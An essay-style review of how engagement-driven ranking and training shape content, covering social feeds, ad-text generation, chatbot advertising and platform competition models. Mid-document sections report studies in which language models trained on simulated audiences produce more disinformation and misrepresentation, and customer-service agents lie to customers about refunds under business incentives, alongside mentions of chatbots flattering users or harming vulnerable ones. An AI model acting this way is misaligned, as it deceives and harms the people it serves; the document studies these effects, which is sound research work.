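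The result can reverse when users differ in their tolerance for tricks. Immorlica and colleagues show this in a version of the model with two types of user, where the tricks are the "moreishness" described by Kleinberg and colleagues. Engagement ranking can beat random recommendations if the two types are not too far apart. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no tricks and the other half tolerate a few. A creator who wants both audiences has to compete mainly on quality, so the more tolerant users get good items with fewer tricks than they would have accepted. If the tolerant users would accept far more tricks, creators do better by writing clickbait for them alone, and random recommendations can again beat engagement ranking.

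The model also implies that when users are all alike, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what they see, because creators divert effort from quality to tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as X has partly done, may improve quality. But better quality does not necessarily help users, who gained nothing from it in the example above.

The evidence from real posts is thin. In the Twitter data that Milli and colleagues collected, angrier tweets tended to have slightly more likes (a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). Immorlica and colleagues treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality, so they read this as support for their prediction that tricks and quality are positively correlated. But likes are also a form of engagement, and the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes.

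The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they open it. Real clickbait works because users can't do this, so the model may understate the harm.

### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018). Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

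Facebook measured its success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how the people involved were connected.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the system favoured divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 likes before the multipliers. Many commenters, however, were criticising BuzzFeed for publishing the list or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care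 struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties gave similar accounts. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the ranking change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook, so these changes may have affected voters who didn't use the platform.

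These accounts are unusually good evidence that producers adapted, because they come from several countries and some producers described conduct they were not proud of. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking change caused. The Polish figure is one team's own estimate, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, because its traffic had just fallen by 13%. A research firm found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. Outside researchers who studied American party pages said that without access to the algorithm they could not identify the cause of the shift they saw, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

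Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes the company's stated aim of "prioritizing posts that inspire interactions". A Facebook spokesman defended the change, telling Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook is to blame for political division as a whole, but the company's researchers made a narrower claim about what publishers and parties chose to post.

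Facebook soon learned of the effect. Its data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare, and in spring 2020 the company removed it for posts about health and civic matters. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he said Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. By then Facebook was knowingly keeping at least part of an effect that nobody had known about at first.

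### Language models trained to win an audience

A publisher learns what works over months, and its staff may object to what they find. A language model can learn the same thing in one round of training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what else such a model learns. (The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander.)

The researchers trained two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each market had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

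For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience picked. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience had thought. Models trained this way generally won more of the audience's votes.

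Training produced modest gains. The largest in the main experiment was for Qwen's social media posts, which the audience preferred to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time after training with text feedback. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of problem. The table shows how many messages had each problem before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

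| Market and problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |

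Nine of the ten rates rose. The best-known figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell in the same market while its posts also became more popular, so a model could win this audience without posting more falsehoods. Even after training, Qwen posted less disinformation than Llama.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. El and Zou ran the check three times on each set of messages. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's sales pitches, and nearly the same share of the trained version's (2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54%).

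The falsehoods were often minor. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the article said at least 78. A model that had learned to add vivid detail would make such mistakes without any tendency to deceive, but the pitch would still mislead a buyer who wanted silicone.

El and Zou also checked whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated audience. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. The training therefore made the descriptions more persuasive to people, though probably not through lies, since the share of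 pitches that misrepresented the product had risen by only about three in a thousand.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, such as age, sex, education and income, populist language and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in the election market was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou point out that real audiences can also draw on outside knowledge and punish a writer who makes things up.

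El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service, which rejected the election task. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### When training for the company did not increase lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) seems to point to the opposite conclusion. The study tested language models as customer service agents whose employers would profit from denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. This made it hard to explain a false denial as ignorance, a possibility that El and Zou's checks could not rule out.

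On average, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of these cases when the researchers gave them a business incentive but no instruction to lie. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that El and Zou used, on conversations that had ended the way the company wanted. It lied in 51% of cases before this training and 52% afterwards. Rewarding lies raised the rate by 5 or 8 points, depending on the method, but neither rise was statistically significant. Training one version on conversations in which the customer got what they were owed cut lying from 51% to 40%.

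The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The customer service experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those in the table above, where no increase is larger than about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for its first comparison runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 9. The training was also limited in scale, with far fewer examples favouring the company than the customer. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended as the company wanted, while 49% ended with the customer getting what they were owed. A model that already lies half the time under pressure may also have less left to learn than one that starts at 1 or 2%.

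### Advertising text that Meta trained on clicks

Companies already train writing tools on the reactions of real audiences. Meta, for example, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, for this tool.

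Advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture and target audience. Meta used pairs of these texts to train a reward model to predict which had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. It then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that scored well, with a penalty for length because the model otherwise wrote too much. Developers use the same method to train chatbots on user ratings, except that here the thousands of people who saw each text have in effect rated it.

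Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. Half of them had an older model trained only to imitate good adverts. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, which would raise a rate of 3% to 3.2%, and created 18.5% more versions of their adverts.

The result does not show that the new text was more misleading, since clearer descriptions also get more clicks and advertisers could edit or reject every suggestion. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are what advertisers want but are too rare to learn from easily. A misleading advert that draws clicks from people who are then disappointed would count as a success on this measure.

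A later system at Meta automates more of the loop. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past A/B tests to predict which adverts do well. A language model wrote variants of human adverts, then used the prediction model's rankings to try to improve on the best. After human review, Meta tested 10 human adverts against 40 of the AI variants, and showed the leading adverts more often as results came in.

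The best AI variant got 45.1% more engagement than the best human advert, and the leads in two further experiments were 46.7% and 36.2%. Part of the lead in the main experiment may come from the AI having four times as many attempts, since the best of 40 will usually beat the best of 10 even if the writers are equally good. The prediction model was unreliable by itself, as the advert it scored highest finished 43rd out of 50.

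Lee and colleagues leave the final choice to live users, so an appeal that nobody at the company had thought of can win if people respond to it. Human reviewers can catch an obviously false claim, but they would find it harder to spot a truthful advert that works mainly on anxious or impulsive people, because the text alone doesn't show who responds to it.

### Adverts beside a chatbot's answer and sources inside it

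Advertisers can now also reach people during conversations with ChatGPT, where OpenAI launched adverts in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

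Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the advert. Advertisers can send OpenAI records of what people later bought. One measurement firm calculated that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT than its search advertising benchmark.

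*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI has put on advertising in ChatGPT. The company labels the adverts, says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and checks whether a conversation is suitable for them, partly to keep adverts away from people who are emotionally vulnerable. This check is especially important in a chatbot because people tell it outright that they are lonely or in debt, which a feed would have to infer. OpenAI also argues that advertising pays for free access to ChatGPT.

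A company that keeps adverts separate from answers can still have an incentive to change the answers. In *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, Schoon (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was testing adverts shown while users wait for a reply. Each further prompt creates another wait, so longer conversations would give the company more chances to show adverts. This is an incentive in the sense used by Carroll and colleagues, but it does not show that OpenAI has acted on it.

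A business can also try to get mentioned in ChatGPT's answer itself, where there is no ad label. Chatbots that search the web base their answers on a few pages, and website owners rewrite their pages to be among them. This is called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of improving a page's place in search results.

In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many website owners do this repeatedly. They used documents on six subjects, including retail products, books and news. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked the documents that could answer a question. The researchers compared 25 features, such as length, headings and number of statistics, and identified the five that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble the top tenth, with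 instructions not to invent facts. A third model scored the documents' quality.

At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better, but this link weakened on all six subjects. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell by an average of 0.07 across subjects, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web questions. When the researchers told the model to imitate randomly chosen features on three of the subjects, the link weakened much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

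The documents generally did not get worse. Their quality barely changed on several subjects and rose for retail products. A check of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4%, so most of the rewriting was not deceptive. Readers who treat a high ranking as a sign of quality are still worse off, because ranking becomes a less reliable guide to quality even though the ranking model has not changed.

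The correlations were weak, and real website owners have far less exact information about what a chatbot favours. Gao and colleagues also kept the same ranking model throughout. In a real service, engineers could retrain the model to discount the imitation, or the model could learn from the altered pages to treat their style as a sign of a good source.

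## How competition for the same attention changes every system

Companies that run feeds and chatbots compete for people's limited free time, so an hour on TikTok is often an hour not spent on Instagram. Each company tunes only its own system, but its test results depend partly on what rival systems offer. Competition could therefore push every system towards an outcome that no company chose. It could also protect users, who can leave a service that treats them badly.

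### The phishing equilibrium

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that free markets produce manipulation as well as useful goods. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not the target. They argue that if people have a weakness that can be exploited for more than the usual profit, someone will exploit it, and they call the result a phishing equilibrium. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where passers-by can smell them. They write that if Cinnabon hadn't thought of this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. Replacing the people in charge would therefore change little.

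Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes phishing worse. When profit margins are narrow, a company can't afford to give up a profitable trick that its rivals use. This argument fits a small companion app better than Meta or Google, which could survive a fall in revenue.

The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, thinks it overstates the problem. If phishing were as pervasive as the book suggests, people would do best to avoid markets. Kling argues that competition, cultural norms and regulation keep mostly decent firms in business, and that the vast majority of deals benefit both sides. People know that cinnamon rolls are unhealthy, and most who smell one walk past. He also complains that Akerlof and Shiller offer no way to predict which markets will have phishing equilibria.

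Reputation can restrain a company only if customers notice what it is doing. Concern for its reputation would give a company a reason to drop the needy replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested from its companion app, but not the curiosity hook, which did not significantly put people off.

Norms have a similar weakness, because an engineer who would refuse to write a manipulative message may not recognise one in a table of test results. Kling distinguishes deliberate deception from harm that is a by-product, and thinks the book confuses the two. Automated testing makes them harder to separate, because a company that keeps whatever changes increase use can exploit a weakness in its users that none of its employees has identified.

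### A race between two platforms

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) gives a more exact account of when competition does harm. In its model, platforms are free to use and earn more when people stay longer. Each platform chooses its addictiveness, d. A higher d makes the platform less worth joining but makes each additional minute on it more tempting. The user sees every platform's d, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them.

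One version of the model gives the value of spending a hours on a platform as:

u = 1 − e^(d − a)

If d is 0, the value starts at zero and rises towards 1, with each minute adding less than the one before. If d is 0.5, the user needs half an hour to get back to zero. But at any point in her visit, the next minute adds more than it would at d = 0, so she has a stronger reason to continue. Ichihashi and Kim suggest habit as one explanation, since someone accustomed to heavy use needs more of it for the same satisfaction. On this interpretation, a far-sighted self chooses what to join and a short-sighted self chooses how long to stay, much like the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

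Suppose the user has two hours a day for such platforms and nothing else she would rather do with them. If there is only one platform, she spends both hours there anyway, so the platform gains nothing by raising d. With d at 0, her welfare is 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.86.

Now add a second platform, also with d at 0. She spends an hour on each, and her welfare rises to 2 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 1.26, because the first hour on a new platform is worth more than a second hour on the old one. But each platform can now take time from the other. She divides her two hours so that the last minute on each platform is equally valuable, which gives the first platform:

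a₁ = 1 + (d₁ − d₂)/2 hours

If the first platform raises its d from 0 to 0.1, it gains 0.05 hours (three minutes) a day, all from its rival. The user's welfare falls from 1.26 to 1.23. She still doesn't quit, because using only the other platform would give her 0.86.

The rival has the same incentive, so both raise d until any further increase would make her quit. They reach that limit when using both platforms is worth no more to her than using one:

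2 × (1 − e^(d − 1)) = 1 − e^(d − 2)

Solving this gives e^d = 1.665, so d is 0.51 and her welfare is 0.77.

| Market | d | Hours on each platform | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Two platforms that both stay at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Two platforms that compete | 0.51 | 1 | 0.77 |

The race leaves the user 0.49 worse off and gains the platforms nothing, since each still has one hour of her time. If raising d also costs money, for example in engineers' salaries, both platforms end up worse off too. Ichihashi and Kim prove that when this cost is high enough, the platforms would make more profit under an agreed cap on addictiveness. They compare the race to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. Unlike a pasture, a user can leave, which limits how addictive the platforms can make their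 services.

### When more competition helps

The harm in this example depends on there being exactly two rivals. With three platforms, the same condition gives a d of only 0.22 and a user welfare of 1.09, which is higher than with a single platform. The user loses less by dropping one platform out of three than one out of two, so each platform has less room to raise d. Her welfare would be higher still, at 1.46, if all three platforms kept d at 0.

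The comparison with a single platform also depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that the platform, which gets her two hours at any d up to 2, picks the level that is best for her. If it picked the worst of these levels, her welfare would be zero and adding a rival would help her. The assumption is unnecessary if raising d costs the platform anything, because the platform then has a reason to keep d at 0.

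A rival can also help the user when platforms can increase the total time people spend. Suppose she has at most one hour, and spending time on platforms lowers her welfare by 0.5 per hour because she has other things to do. On a single platform with d at 0, she would leave after 42 minutes. The platform can get the other 18 minutes by raising d to 0.31, which reduces her welfare from the visit to 0. Two competing platforms would raise d only to 0.16, leaving her with a welfare of 0.07, because she could drop one and still use the other.

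Competition is therefore most harmful when platforms can gain time only from each other. Real markets probably fall in between. The total time people spend isn't fixed, since participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut it when they could set their own limits. The model also assumes that users know how addictive a platform is before they join. If they underestimate it, they will join platforms they should avoid, and the threat of users leaving will restrain companies less.

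Some features make a service both more valuable and more absorbing, as a better search function might. If the model includes only such features, competition always improves quality.

In this model, a limit of one hour on each platform would stop platforms from competing for a larger share of the user's time and restore her welfare to 1.26. The limit has to apply to all users, because platforms set d for everyone. A limit on total time would not stop the competition. Subscriptions would reduce d to 0 because companies would no longer earn more from longer use. But each company could charge 0.40, the amount that a second platform adds to her welfare. That would leave her with 0.47, which in this example is less than she gets from free, addictive platforms.

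### A rival that changes an app's best policy

Competition can also increase what an app loses when a user skips a day. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary version of Instagram. At each visit, the app chooses between content that earns more now and content that increases the user's interest. The example labels it healthy use when a user with moderate interest opens the app on 60% of days, and addiction when a user with high interest opens it on 90%.

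The app can keep interest moderate and earn 1 per visit, or it can give up 6 in revenue at the first visit to make interest high and earn 1 per visit after that. It discounts future income by 5% a day.

| | Total value of keeping interest moderate | Total value of making interest high |
|---|---|---|
| Before rivals change | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| After rivals become more addictive | 9.4 | 10.7 |

At first, Instagram makes slightly more profit by keeping a user moderately interested than highly interested. Then rival apps become more addictive, so a user who skips a day is half as likely to open Instagram the next day. Skipped days now cost Instagram more, so its best policy is to keep the user highly interested. The user then opens it on more than 80% of days, up from 60%. Under the old policy, use would have fallen to about 43% of days. Instagram ends up with more use but less profit than before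 its rivals changed.

Nobody at Instagram has to know what its rivals did. A long enough A/B test of the two policies would favour moderate interest before the rivals' change and high interest after it, even though Instagram's own software and goals are the same.

Calvano and colleagues chose numbers that made the two policies almost equally profitable at first, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible. It is also unclear whether the user is worse off. The app increases interest by giving up revenue, for example by showing fewer adverts, and many people would call that an improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, the same mechanism leads an app to make its users more satisfied, and the calculation is the same whether "high interest" means addiction or satisfaction.

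### When differently biased chatbots protect the user

The case for competition is stronger when companies are biased in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults chatbots made by different drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also favours its own drugs. If the biases cancel out, the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's, even though no single company's does.

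Their general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' interests must come close to the user's:

user's interest ≈ w₁ × company 1's interest + w₂ × company 2's interest + … + a constant

The weights can't be negative, and ε is the largest error in the approximation. In one version of the model, each company commits to a chatbot, and the user tries them all and chooses the one that helps her most. Collina and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a chatbot that fully shares her interests.

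If the user were doing much worse than that, any company could offer the chatbot that is best for her, and she would choose it. Because the weighted average of the companies' interests is close to hers, a large gain for her must also benefit at least one company. That company would offer her the better chatbot, so the bad outcome couldn't be stable.

To test whether the condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model rate ethical scenarios and films using 100 different wordings of its instructions. They compared its ratings with a target set, which for films was the average of people's ratings. The best weighted average had about half the error of the best single wording for the scenarios, and less than a third for the films. But the unweighted average of the film ratings did worse than the best single wording, so the errors did not just cancel out.

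### What happens when every company has the same bias

The condition fails if all the companies have the same bias towards engagement. Suppose each company's interest consists of:

user's interest + b × engagement + a bias towards its own brand

Averaging can cancel out the brand biases but not the b × engagement term, because every company has it. If engagement ranges from 0 to 1, the error ε is b/2, and the user can lose as much as b while the guarantee still holds.

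Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to go to a party or stay at home and chat. The party is equally likely to be good, which is worth 1 to her, or bad, which is worth 0. Staying to chat is worth 0.4. The chatbots have enough information to determine which kind of party it is. With honest advice, she goes only to good parties and gets 0.7 on average. Each chatbot's company cares about her benefit but also gains 0.8 if she stays, so it always prefers her to stay.

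The most profitable chatbot tells her to stay whenever the party is bad, and also two thirds of the time when it is good. When she hears this advice, there is a 40% chance that the party is good, so going is worth no more than staying and she may as well follow the advice. On average she gets 0.5, the same as if she had ignored the chatbot and always gone.

If every company offers this chatbot, none gains by switching to an honest one. The user would choose the company that switched, but that company's average payoff would fall from 1.17 to 1.10. Adding more companies with the same bias doesn't change this. Honest advice from every company would also be stable, because the user would ignore any company that became less honest. Competition between companies that share a bias can therefore lead to either outcome, so honest advice is possible but not guaranteed.

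In this model, one company without the bias would be enough to restore the guarantee, because it would gain by being honest and the user would choose it. A company that charges a flat fee and pays for the computing behind each message might prefer shorter conversations.

There is some evidence that chatbots share biases. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, whichever company made it, favoured the user's side. Their test measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show what the companies wanted.

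The model by Collina and colleagues also omits an important motive, because its companies care about what the user ends up doing but gain nothing when she chooses their chatbot. Real companies do gain from being chosen, which gives them a reason to offer honest advice if users can tell which chatbot serves them best. If users instead choose the chatbot that feels best to talk to, companies have a reason to flatter them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users correctly interpret everything the chatbots tell them.

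This assumption also matters in their later paper on markets with many users, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026). If companies can tailor their chatbots to each person, competition can protect every user under a similar condition. If each company must offer everyone the same chatbot, there can be a stable outcome in which no chatbot provides useful information. A company may withhold facts that would help one user because the same facts would lead another user to do something the company dislikes.

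Williams and colleagues found the opposite danger in their training experiments, where a chatbot that could tell its users apart gave harmful answers to the 2% who rewarded such answers. The results differ because users in the market model choose the chatbot that is really best for them, while the vulnerable users in the experiments approved of answers that harmed them.

### Software that compares platforms for the user

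If people find it hard to judge what serves them, software might do it for them. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, studied a market in which each user has an agent that collects recommendations from competing platforms and picks one. Platforms can't change what an item is worth to the user, but they can exaggerate it:

claimed value = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

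Here λ is the platform's level of exaggeration, from 0 for honesty to 1 for claiming that everything is perfect. If the agent takes claims at face value, every platform setting λ to 1 is a stable outcome, because a platform that becomes honest while the others exaggerate is chosen less often. The agent then has to choose at random. If three items are really worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the user gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.9.

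Zheng and colleagues then let the agent keep a record of each platform's past exaggeration and subtract it from new claims. This works even if the platforms keep exaggerating. If a platform always claims 1 and delivers 0.5, the agent learns to treat its claims as 0.5. In simulated markets, users with such agents ended up 0.048 better off on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if they had stayed with their original platform, though about a third were worse off.

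Early on, the average user was worse off too. The agent learns about a platform only by trying it, so each additional platform requires more trials. In an extreme case with 20 platforms, the user's original platform is worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, and the remaining 18 are worth nothing, but all claim to be perfect. Over the first ten choices, the user gets at most 0.15 on average, compared with 0.5 from staying on the original platform.

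In markets built from Amazon product data, the records reduced the damage from exaggeration, but users did not clearly do better than on their original platform. The items were closer in value and the agents chose partly at random, so they often missed the best item, which was only slightly better than the others.

After a user consumed an item, the agents in these simulations learned its exact value. A real agent might have to estimate that value from the user's behaviour. If the agent used watch time, a platform could earn a good record with videos that people found hard to stop watching.

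### Why separate systems come to behave alike

Systems can develop the same behaviour without communicating. Suppose the companies behind a video app, a news app and a chatbot each test a version that ends every item with an unanswered question. They all measure return visits over two weeks, and their users are equally curious. The new version gets more return visits in each test, so all three companies launch it.

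The workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that large platforms rely on similar measures and short launch tests. Companies that use the same measures tend to miss the same harms. If one company surveyed its users after three months and found that they regretted the time they spent on a feature, it might remove that feature and give its rivals' users an alternative. If every company's testing software reports only the first two weeks, no company has a reason to offer that alternative. However, similar features are weak evidence of this process, because companies also copy each other deliberately.

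Companies can also become alike by building on the same AI models. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose from a shared pool of models and compete for users, who go to whichever platform serves them best. In one example, two platforms serve two groups of users of equal size. The first two rows of the table give the scores from the paper, and the third is an invented model with the same effect as the one added in the paper.

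| Model | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.76 |

When only the first two models are available, one platform chooses the first and attracts group A, while the other chooses the second and attracts group B. Average quality is 0.85. When the third model becomes available, the platform serving group A switches to it. The other platform then does better by also switching and sharing both groups than by keeping only group B. Both platforms now use the third model, and average quality falls to 0.84. Group B no longer gets the model that served it best, although that model is still available.

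The loss is small, and Wei and colleagues measure how well a model serves its users, not whether it manipulates them. But the same reasoning applies if platforms choose models by how long people talk to them. A flattering model could spread to many products because each company found that it did well with most users. Those products would then share its faults, and users could not escape them by switching from one to another.

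### How this compares with pricing algorithms

Software that sets prices can also produce a joint result without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day, but the other's software then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 a day from then on.

Software that counts only today's profit will undercut the other station. If it instead gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before, keeping the price high is worth 100 in total, while undercutting is worth 15 + 45 = 60. In simulations, economists have found that learning programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Drivers then pay more without any agreement between the stations.

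In the race between addictive platforms, too, each system follows its own score and users end up worse off. But the two stations benefit from high prices, earning 10 a day instead of 5, whereas each platform ends up with the same hour it had before. The stations' owners would therefore oppose a rule that lowered prices, while the platform companies might welcome one that capped addictiveness.

The two processes also leave different evidence. High prices last because each program would respond to a price cut by the other, so an investigator can look for that response. A platform gains users' time by becoming more addictive even if its rival never responds, as long as users don't leave. Two platforms could therefore be racing to become more addictive without a regulator finding any sign that they were reacting to each other.

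When companies look further ahead, the effects can also differ between markets. It keeps petrol prices high, but it could discourage platforms from adding addictive features if those features are expensive and each company expects its rival to copy them. An explicit agreement to hold back would be more reliable, but competition authorities are wary of agreements between rivals, even when the rivals say customers will benefit.

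## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Models of competing platforms show how feeds could harm people, but only experiments can show how real feeds affect them. Most of these experiments are about American politics, and many measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 points, about the average in one recent American sample.

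A feed can change how long people stay without changing their beliefs, or change their beliefs without making them more hostile, so researchers can infer little about one of these outcomes from evidence about another.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes experiments that Meta ran with outside academics. In the best known, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed.

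People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram. Iyer reports that they used TikTok and YouTube more. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds.

These large changes in exposure had no detectable effect on political attitudes, knowledge of the election or turnout. The 95% confidence interval for affective polarisation ran from about −0.03 to +0.03 SD. On the thermometer, 0.03 SD is roughly one point, and the American gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The experiment therefore rules out an effect bigger than about two years of that trend, at least from changing one person's feed for about six weeks, the average time before participants answered the questions.

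Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, removing all reshared posts cut political news from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed and reduced time spent by about 5%. It did not detectably change polarisation, but participants' news knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Posts from neutral sources mostly replaced the removed ones, so the experiment did not test what happens when people see many more posts from the other political side.

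Meta said it had no power to restrict or alter the findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed the ranked feed partway through the experiment. After the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had concluded that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but had not reported these changes.

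In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and his co-authors found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election. The ranked feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a difference of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would usually have had about 78, and the difference would be roughly 22%.

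This probably overstates the correction, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. But the criticism makes it unsafe to conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

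Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat covers the critics' general point, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking used for comparison had changed during the study.

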